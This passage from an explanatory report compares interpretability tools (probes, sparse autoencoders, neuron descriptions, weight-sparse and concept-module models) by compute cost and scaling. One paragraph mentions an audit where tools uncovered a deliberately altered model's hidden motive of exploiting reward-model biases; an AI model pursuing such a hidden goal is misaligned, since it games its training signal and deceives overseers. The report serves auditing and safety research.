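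The evidence on steering is also more mixed than this example suggests. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a recent paper reporting that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. That paper responds to an earlier benchmark that had found the opposite.

### The case for unsupervised discovery

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that detecting harmful intent was a poor test of autoencoders, because even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not give a better classifier. A probe can already use everything in the activation to match the labels. In the same discussion, another researcher argued that unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, is the only way to learn something new about a model.

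The audit of the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why unsupervised tools matter. A natural language autoencoder helped agents find the model's hidden motive, "exploiting the biases of reward models". Nobody would have trained a probe for that motive without already suspecting it. Training a thousand probes takes very little compute, but someone has to think of a thousand properties and find examples of each.

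Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He was more interested in known problems for which nobody can build a suitable dataset. For example, if a model is trained on questions whose answers its trainers know, "say what is true" and "say what the trainers believe" lead to the same answers unless the trainers are wrong. A probe cannot learn the difference from these examples, but an unsupervised tool might find separate latents for the two.

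One respondent doubted that this would be a common problem if developers put as much effort into data as into interpretability. Marks's own example has also become weaker. He and others used latents to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without any gender labels, but simply deleting gendered words turned out to work well too.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability tools carry an overhead but are compared on the same metrics as methods without it, so research that improves understanding without raising a score may not survive. DeepMind responds that understanding can itself be the measured task, for instance by predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Success on such a task seems a reasonable requirement for a tool that costs thousands of dollars, though it does little to show which basic research will be useful later.

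### Reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. If neurons are readable, researchers don't need to train a dictionary, because the subject model already computes its neurons.

Much of the early evidence that individual neurons are hard to interpret came from InceptionV1, an image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99% to 100% of their last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. This counts against superposition as the explanation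 for InceptionV1's mixed neurons, but image models may differ from language models.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimated that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable. Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He treats this as one concept that grew, but a stricter reader might count two. He also warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes.

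*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Setting all but the 320 strongest of these (7.8%) to zero raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

A 2.9% increase in loss is what a developer would get by training with about 40% less compute. This estimate uses Madsen and colleagues' fits for ordinary language models, in which loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.06. It is only a rough guide because the fits come from smaller models, but the discarded neurons evidently contribute to the model's predictions.

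Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because a description that gets only the general topic right will often pass. In a harder test, the model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing a deleted neuron with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

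### The cost of describing neurons

Without a dictionary to train, descriptions become the main expense. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.33 million neurons. At the tenth of a cent that Patel and colleagues paid per latent, labelling them all would cost about $1,300. Agents cost much more. *Automating interpretability with agents 2* reports $0.39 to $1.70 per autoencoder latent for an agent that reads passages that activate the latent, forms a hypothesis, writes new text to test it, and steers the model to see what changes. At those prices, describing all the neurons would cost between $520,000 and $2.3 million, or twice that if each pole of a neuron needs its own description.

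Transcoders with 256K latents at every layer of the same model would have 16 million latents in total. Training them on 8 billion tokens would cost about $12,000 at half of peak speed, and describing the latents with agents would cost $6 million to $28 million. Using neurons instead would save far more on descriptions than on training, though the two savings would be about equal with cheap labels.

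Neurons exist only in the MLPs, so someone studying attention outputs or the residual stream still needs another tool. But Arora and colleagues have shown that neurons can be enough to trace a computation through the MLPs.

### How many neurons does a token need?

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9%.

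Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which use all their parameters on every token:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
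|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For Gemma 3 27B, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer, while the less sparse of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders use about 100 latents per layer. This comparison somewhat favors the transcoders, because replacing every MLP with one would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. Still, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for one token, so researchers would have to select the neurons that affected a particular answer, as they do with latents in an attribution graph.

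The 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model also excludes a shared expert that runs on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left intact. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. inneratom-ai reduced the share needed to 12% by ranking all the active neurons together.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

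Another objection is that a neuron description based on ordinary text may be wrong for unusual inputs, which safety researchers care about most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, so this is a reason to test neurons further, but not to prefer sparse autoencoders to them.

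### Training models to be readable

A developer can also try to make the model itself simpler. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small OpenAI models in which most parameters are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest numbers in each table of parameters and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

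The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The remaining part, called the circuit, was about 16 times smaller than its counterpart in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

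Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label. However, each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a researcher-day.

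A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as an ordinary model of the same ability. It needs far more parameters to perform as well, and chips can't skip the zeros efficiently. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Training is also difficult because the method must calculate possible changes to all the parameters before choosing which ones to keep. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

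If the same ratio held for a model as capable as Gemma 2 9B, training would take between 4.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 700 times the compute for Gemma Scope. At half of peak speed, that would cost $62 million to $620 million. The method may not work at that size, because keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is still a challenge, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026.

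Gao and colleagues propose studying ordinary models with sparse ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type then made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other type. To save compute on a large model, they suggest covering only a narrow and important kind of text, such as cases of deception.

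Later work supports parts of this approach and questions others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication with training code about three times as fast. It also gives four lines of evidence that the circuits left after pruning misrepresent what the full model does. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits did not pass the strictest tests of whether they match the full model.

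### Cheaper ways to build in readability

Changing only part of a model takes much less compute. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained finished models further to use fewer connections between tokens. Each possible connection has a gate, and training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, ended up using 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to 2.29.

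Circuits in the modified models had up to 100 times fewer connections. This could help with attribution graphs, which usually can't show why attention moved information from one token to another. But the MLPs are as hard to read as before, so the researchers still used cross-layer transcoders for them. Anyone who studies the modified model also has to assume that the original works similarly. The experiments used texts of at most 512 tokens, much shorter than what chat models handle.

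Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs instead put a readable layer, called a concept module, at the end of their model Steerling-8B. The module splits the last activation into three parts: more than 33,000 concepts with human labels, further concepts that the model learns without labels, and a remainder. The output is a weighted sum of these parts, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the choice of a word.

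The module has 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and adds about the same share to training compute. The model took 7.6 × 10²² FLOP to train, so the module accounts for about 3 × 10²¹, a twentieth of the compute for Gemma Scope. This doesn't include labelling over a trillion tokens of training text with concepts. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

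The effect on scaling that Madsen and colleagues describe as a small, fixed offset is a change in the exponents of their fits, so its effect grows with model size. In their experiments the change favoured the module. They attribute this partly to a distortion in the smallest models, where the module had more parameters than everything else combined. The fits are therefore weak evidence about frontier models.

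A more basic problem, raised in a comment on *Steerling-8B*, is that only the final activation passes through the concepts. The model might therefore appear interpretable while the labelled concepts play no real part in its decisions. The calculation guarantees that each concept contributes to the output what the software reports, but it does not explain how the layers before the module arrived at those concepts, which a safety researcher would often want to know.

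Google DeepMind wrote in its December 2025 essay that there were no signs of readable models becoming computationally efficient enough for frontier use. Steerling-8B now shows that a readable final layer can be efficient, but the assessment still holds for models that are readable throughout.

### Matching the method to the question

The table gives rough initial costs at $2.50 per H100-hour. The figures for probes, steering vectors and autoencoders are for Gemma 2 9B.

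| Question | Method | Initial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does this prompt have a property we can name? | Linear probe | 2 cents, plus labelled examples |
| What would the model do without a known tendency? | Steering vector | Less than a cent, plus two prompts |
| Which parts of the MLPs led to this answer? | Raw neurons | No training; $0.001 to $1.70 per description |
| Which attention connections does this task need? | Sparse attention | Further training of a finished model |
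| Which concepts favoured this word at the last step? | Concept module | About 4% of training compute, plus labelled text |
| How does a simple behaviour work in full? | Weight-sparse model | 100 to 1,000 times the training compute |
| What is in this layer that nobody thought to look for? | One wide sparse autoencoder | About $400, including cheap labels |

Training a single autoencoder costs $400, which is a weaker reason to avoid it than the risk that no latent will capture the concept of interest. In DeepMind's test, no single latent detected harmful intent as well as a linear probe did. Cost matters more for a suite like Gemma Scope, which would take about $83,000 of H100 time to train. Before spending that much, a developer should know which questions need autoencoders on every layer and can't be answered with neurons or a few probes.

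## How does the cost grow as models grow?

As models grow, a suite of sparse autoencoders takes the same share of pretraining compute if the autoencoders' width grows in proportion to the dimension of the model's activations. The share rises steeply if larger models need many more latents than that, and the largest published runs suggest that capturing a complete set of features would require many more.

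### The share of pretraining compute

Consider a dense model with L layers and activations of d numbers, pretrained on D tokens. In the standard transformer design, each layer has about 4d² parameters in its attention part and 8d² in its MLP, so the whole model has about 12Ld². By the 6 FLOP rule,

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × 12Ld² × D = 72Ld²D

A suite that covers three sites in every layer has autoencoders at 3L places. Each autoencoder has M latents, trains on T tokens and takes 12dM FLOP per token. With S sparsity levels at every place,

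suite compute = 3L × S × 12dM × T = 36LSdMT

The suite's share of pretraining compute is therefore

share = SMT / (2dD)

The number of layers cancels, because a deeper model takes more compute to pretrain and needs more autoencoders in the same proportion.

For Gemma 2 9B, with five sparsity levels, 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens per autoencoder,

share = (5 × 131,072 × 8 × 10⁹) / (2 × 3,584 × 8 × 10¹²) ≈ 9%

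Counting the FLOP for these 630 autoencoders directly gives about 7%. The formula's estimate is too high because 12Ld² gives 6.5 billion parameters for this model, which has 9.2 billion. Its MLPs are larger than in the standard design, and its vocabulary is large. The rest of Gemma Scope's 15% went to autoencoders with other widths or for other models.

The formula is easier to read as a product:

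share = (S / 2) × (M / d) × (T / D)

For Gemma 2 9B, that is 2.5 × 37 × 0.001. If a developer keeps M/d fixed, the result doesn't depend on the size of the model. *Qwen-Scope* does this for its dense models. Its standard width is 16 times the activation length, so the autoencoders have 32K latents for activations of 2,048 numbers and 80K for activations of 5,120.

Longer pretraining lowers the share. For Gemma 3 27B, with two sparsity levels and 262,144 latents, the formula gives just under 3%, assuming each autoencoder trained on 8 billion tokens. This is lower than for Gemma 2 9B mainly because DeepMind used fewer sparsity levels and Google pretrained the model on more tokens (14 trillion).

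Collecting the activations takes T/(3D) of the pretraining compute, or about 0.03% for Gemma 2 9B, and this fraction doesn't depend on the model's size either. Disk space grows more slowly than the parameter count, because it is proportional to L × d rather than L × d². If depth and activation length grow in proportion, a model with 100 times as many parameters needs about 22 times as much disk space.

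The favourable result depends on M and T. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B's 9% would change if the model had 100 times as many parameters and the same number of pretraining tokens. Its depth and activation length would each be 4.6 times as large.

| Growth in latents per autoencoder | Growth in tokens per autoencoder | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6× (in step with d) | None | 9% |
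| 100× (in step with parameters) | None | 200% |
| 100× (in step with parameters) | 100× (in step with latents) | 20,000% |

### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active on each token count towards pretraining compute, so the share becomes

share = 6LSdMT / (active parameters × D)

The Qwen team's suite covers Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model with 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 40 layers, activations of 2,048 numbers and about 3 billion active parameters. A suite of the same width takes a quarter as much compute for the mixture-of-experts model as for the dense one. But pretraining the mixture-of-experts model takes only a ninth as much compute per token, so if both models were trained on the same amount of text, the suite's compute as a share of pretraining compute is about 2.25 times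 as large for the mixture-of-experts model.

At a width of 16 times the activation length, the two shares are almost equal again. But the Qwen team also trained autoencoders with a width of 64 times the activation length for its mixture-of-experts models, to capture finer-grained features. At that width, the mixture-of-experts share is about 3.6 times the dense model's.

The total number of parameters may also affect how many latents an autoencoder needs. Kimi K2 activates only 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, according to AIwire's *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025). If the unused parameters store knowledge about other topics, the model may represent many more concepts than a dense model with the same pretraining compute. Its autoencoder would then need more latents, and training it would take more compute relative to pretraining. Published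 scaling laws for autoencoders don't settle whether the number of latents should scale with active or total parameters.

### The runs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained very wide autoencoders on a single layer of a commercial model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) used 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens for GPT-4, with activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model.

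With its activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstructions with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. The 10% figure is more worrying for safety work, because whatever distinguishes GPT-4 from a much weaker model may depend on information that the autoencoder lost.

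In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. All three reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The share of dead latents, which never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, rose from 2% in the narrowest autoencoder to 65% in the widest, leaving the widest with about 12 million live latents.

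Dead latents take up compute and memory without helping to explain the model. Gao and colleagues reduced their number by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that gives dead latents a training signal. Only 7% of the latents in their largest autoencoder were dead. That left about 15 million live latents, more than in Anthropic's autoencoder, which was twice as wide.

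### What the scaling laws predict

Gao and colleagues also trained many smaller autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the results. With k active latents per token and M latents in total, the reconstruction error after full training is

error = e^(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k ln M) + e^(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation. The left term shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider. The right term doesn't contain M, so it is a floor that extra width can't remove. These are the formula's predictions, and the two largest widths are far beyond anything Gao and colleagues trained:

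| Latents | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131 thousand | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 128 active latents, three quarters of the error at 16.8 million total latents would remain no matter how many more were added. Increasing the total to a billion would lower the error by only about 0.03.

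Wider autoencoders also need more text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for full training grew roughly as M^0.65, where M is the number of latents. An autoencoder with 128 times as many latents would need about 23 times as many tokens and 3,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues noted that this trend can't continue forever, because each latent would get almost no examples to learn from. Beyond that point, text would have to grow in proportion to width, and compute in proportion to the square of width.

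The scaling laws are also relevant to whether width can simply scale with d. In tests on a series of smaller models built like GPT-4, with the number of active latents fixed at 32, larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly than it did for smaller subject models.

Koriagin and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller models. With 32K latents, the best explained variance was 0.796 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.743 for Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1 8B, each doubling of width added 0.02 to 0.03 to explained variance in their longest runs. If the gain is the same on Qwen3-8B, matching the smaller model's explained variance would take about four times as many latents, though its activations are only twice as long. The suite's share of pretraining compute would then double between the two models. This rough estimate from two points suggests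 that width has to grow faster than d.

Both comparisons keep the number of active latents fixed, which may disadvantage larger models if they use more concepts per token. Allowing more active latents would lower the error without increasing training compute, but a person would have more latents to read per token.

The amount of training text may also have to grow. Goodfire estimates that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful autoencoder on a smaller model, but that a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking requires billions because large models make finer distinctions. This estimate is based on the company's practical experience, not a measured scaling law.

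### How many latents would a complete set need?

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their widest autoencoder. To find out what determines whether a concept has a latent, they searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. A concept became more likely than not to have one at a frequency a little below once in N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. The widest autoencoder had 12 million live latents, so its threshold was somewhat below once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an autoencoder with around a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues also pointed out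 that if each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents.

Some of the extra latents in a wider autoencoder divide existing concepts more finely, while others represent new ones. In the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues compared, one latent for San Francisco in the narrowest became two in the middle one and eleven in the widest, each covering something more specific. The two wider autoencoders also had latents for earthquakes, with no counterpart nearby in the narrowest. This subdivision may have no natural end, and the researchers had no estimate of how many features the model has.

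Anthropic's researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features. Doing so for every layer, they wrote, would take much more compute than training the model had. Anthropic's announcement called finding a full set "cost-prohibitive" with the methods of the time. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says a frontier model may have "billions or trillions of features" and that finding them would be challenging even with OpenAI's improved methods.

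Neither company based its statement on a count of the concepts in a model, but Anthropic's statement has better support because it rests on the boroughs and the frequency threshold. Both companies suggested dividing autoencoders into experts to make larger numbers of latents feasible. Switch autoencoders later did this for small models.

### Error that more latents may not remove

The floor in OpenAI's formula surprised Gao and colleagues. One possible reason for the floor is that activations contain noise, which no dictionary can describe efficiently. Another is that some of the activations' structure doesn't consist of separate directions that switch on and off. The formula that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to their replay runs has a similar limit, a ceiling of 0.76 on explained variance.

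In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) could predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector, and more than 90% of its length, using a linear function of the original activation. The part they couldn't predict this way seems to be different in kind. It contained fewer features that a wider autoencoder might still learn, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. It also accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the subject model's predictions.

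In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models while width grew tenfold. They studied 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders on the residual stream and fitted a separate scaling law to each of the 68 layers in the two smaller models. The benefit of extra width varied from layer to layer, and the shape of the activations predicted this variation better than depth alone.

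In a controlled test on 150 artificial datasets, the number of independent ways the activations vary around a given point determined how fast a sparse autoencoder's error fell with width. The curvature of the surface they lie on determined how much error remained at the largest width, because a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations from a few straight directions, which fit a curved surface poorly.

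Most Gemma 2 layers have autoencoders in only two widths, too few to distinguish a floor from slow progress. Zaher and colleagues could estimate floors at six layers, and the floors ranked in the order they had predicted. Using the same width at every layer, as the published suites mostly do, therefore probably wastes compute on layers where extra latents help little.

Curved structures might also use up latents that could have gone to rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points around a circle. Two numbers can locate any point in the circle's plane, but the autoencoders lowered their loss by using dozens of latents, each covering a short arc.

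Their mathematical model treats training as a choice of where to spend a limited number of latents. The i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a feature falls as n^−β when n latents describe it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, then

features found ∝ (number of latents)^((1+β)/(1+α))

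With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for instance, an autoencoder with 1,000 times as many latents would find only about 160 times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents were used for the curved feature.

Real autoencoders seem to divide up curved structures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes latents that each respond to a small region of a structure such as the days of the week. It is less clear how many latents this takes. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, the loss levelled off after a small number of latents. They left open whether this case describes language models.

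Anthropic's frequency threshold is some evidence against the worst case, in which common curved structures absorb most of the new latents. The threshold fell in inverse proportion to the number of live latents across all three autoencoders, and in the worst case it should have fallen more slowly. However, this evidence covers only autoencoders with up to 12 million live latents and concepts with simple one-word names.

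### Is a complete set the right aim?

An autoencoder can represent a concept without having a dedicated latent for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder with one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. Together, these identify New York City. A moderate number of general latents could describe many rare concepts this way, if researchers were willing to read combinations. But combinations are harder to search for than single labels.

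Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reproduce every activation with a single active latent by having a separate latent for every possible activation. The error would be zero, but we would learn nothing from the dictionary. Lowering the error therefore can't be the only aim, and the billions of latents it might take may not be worth the compute and storage they require.

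Cammarata objects to extracting a full list of features and would study the network's own neurons instead. A dense model has a fixed number of neurons, so a complete list of them has a known size, but the number needed for each token also grows with model size.

Completeness matters most for safety claims that something is absent from a model, such as any representation of a dangerous plan. To make such a claim, an auditor would have to know that the tools would have found the representation if it existed. An autoencoder that lacks latents for 40% of London's boroughs can't support that claim. It can still help show that a representation is present, because a latent that responds to deception is useful evidence however many others are missing. A developer investigating a particular behaviour may need only a partial dictionary of latents, trained on relevant text.

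### A trillion-parameter example

Kimi K2 is a useful example because Moonshot has published its architecture. The model has 61 layers, activations of 7,168 numbers, and 32 billion active parameters. Pretraining it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A suite in the style of Gemma Scope would cover 183 places in the model at five sparsity levels, or 915 autoencoders in total. The table compares the width of DeepMind's standard wide autoencoders with that of OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, using each developer's token count. It assumes ordinary matrix multiplication at half of peak speed and 4 bytes per stored number.

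| | 131K latents, 8 billion tokens | 16.8 million latents, 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| All 915 | 8.3 × 10²² FLOP | 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compared with pretraining | 2.8% | 18 times as much |
| H100-hours | 46,000 | 30 million |
| Price at $2.50 per H100-hour | $116,000 | $74 million |
| Stored activations | 42 petabytes | 210 petabytes |

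The narrower suite takes only a third more compute than all of Gemma Scope, for a model with about 100 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B. This is a smaller share of pretraining compute than for Gemma 2 9B because Moonshot trained Kimi on more text and Kimi's activations are twice as long. Disk space is the harder requirement to meet, but storing 2 bytes per number and replaying a buffer of 320 million tokens would reduce it to about 0.84 petabytes.

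Training a single autoencoder with 16.8 million latents takes about as much compute as all of Gemma Scope. The autoencoder has 240 billion parameters, and training it requires the memory of roughly 48 H100s. Replay would help much less at this width. If the buffer kept growing in proportion to the number of latents, as it did in the longest runs by Koriagin and colleagues, at least 20 billion of the autoencoder's 40 billion training tokens would have to be distinct.

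A developer could reduce the cost of the wide suite to about $4.9 million by covering only the residual stream at one sparsity level. This leaves 61 autoencoders, which together take 1.2 times the pretraining compute. Sparse kernels could reduce the FLOP count by up to a factor of six, because only the encoder's forward pass would still involve every latent, but running time would fall by less.

For an autoencoder with a billion latents, the compute estimate depends heavily on how much training text it needs. If the number of tokens grows as M^0.65, where M is the number of latents, starting from OpenAI's 40 billion tokens, training one autoencoder takes about 16 times Kimi K2's pretraining compute. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to M, it takes about 69 times. Each autoencoder covers one of 183 places in the model, so Anthropic's 2024 statement that a full set would take far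 more compute than pretraining still looks right for ordinary autoencoders.

### The largest models so far

Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 trained to reason at length before answering, seems to be the largest model of known size with a published sparse autoencoder. Goodfire described the autoencoder, which covers one layer, in February 2026. It used the latents to steer the model's reasoning while the model was writing.

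Goodfire had earlier trained two autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. According to *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, one used general reasoning text for training and the other used mathematics. The download page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, also includes a database of the passages that most strongly activate each latent, because few independent researchers can run the model to find those passages. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes autoencoders trained on a dense model with 70 billion parameters and explores the latents at an intermediate layer.

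Suites that cover every layer stop at much smaller models:

| Subject model | Parameters | What the autoencoders cover |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | One layer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | One layer, two kinds of text |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | At least one intermediate layer |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion active) | Residual stream at all 40 layers |
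| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | Three sites at all 62 layers |
| GPT-4 | Not published | One layer |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Not published | One layer |

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares five open suites. Four of them cover all three sites, and the largest model they were trained on is Gemma 3 27B. AI companies may have trained larger, unpublished suites on their own models.

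Training a suite of 131K-latent autoencoders for Kimi K2 would cost about $116,000, so compute alone doesn't explain the gap between 27 billion parameters and a trillion. Running a trillion-parameter model while copying out activations from every layer is harder. Goodfire had to modify specialised software to collect activations from a single layer efficiently, and a three-site suite needs 183 times as much data per token. Methods that need no trained dictionary have already been applied to larger models, and Cammarata reports similar results from reading neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

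## What can safety budgets pay for?

At late 2026 prices, renting the chips to train a suite the size of Gemma Scope costs about $100,000. Anthropic probably spends that much on computation for safety work every two hours or less. A university group would need a large grant to train one, and the grant would not give it access to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep private.

### Chip prices at the end of 2026

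SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price at $2.95 on 28 November, so estimates based on $2.50 an hour are now about 15% too low.

Reported H100 rental prices also depend on what is measured. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. The table applies all three prices to three tools.

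| Tool | H100-hours | At $2.74 | At $2.95 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA for one layer of Gemma 3 27B | 576 | $1,600 | $1,700 | $2,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 | $10,500 | $11,300 | $13,600 |
| Suite the size of Gemma Scope | 35,000 | $96,000 | $103,000 | $124,000 |

The NLA figure is a measured time and leaves out the summaries for the supervised stage. The other two figures assume the chips run at half their peak speed. At the efficiency Draye and colleagues reached on a smaller model, the cross-layer transcoder would take about 25,000 hours and cost $74,000. A group's skill at running large jobs can therefore matter more than the rental price.

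At these prices, a job that fits on H100s is no cheaper to run on Nvidia's newer B200 or H200, because the H100 offers more arithmetic and more memory per dollar. The B200 rents for $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times as much as an H100, and does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic. The H200 rents for $6.88 an hour and has 1.8 times the H100's memory, but does the same amount of arithmetic.

### What Anthropic spends

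Anthropic disclosed its total spending on computation as it prepared to sell shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended prospectus, reports $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Both amounts include the cost of serving customers as well as research.

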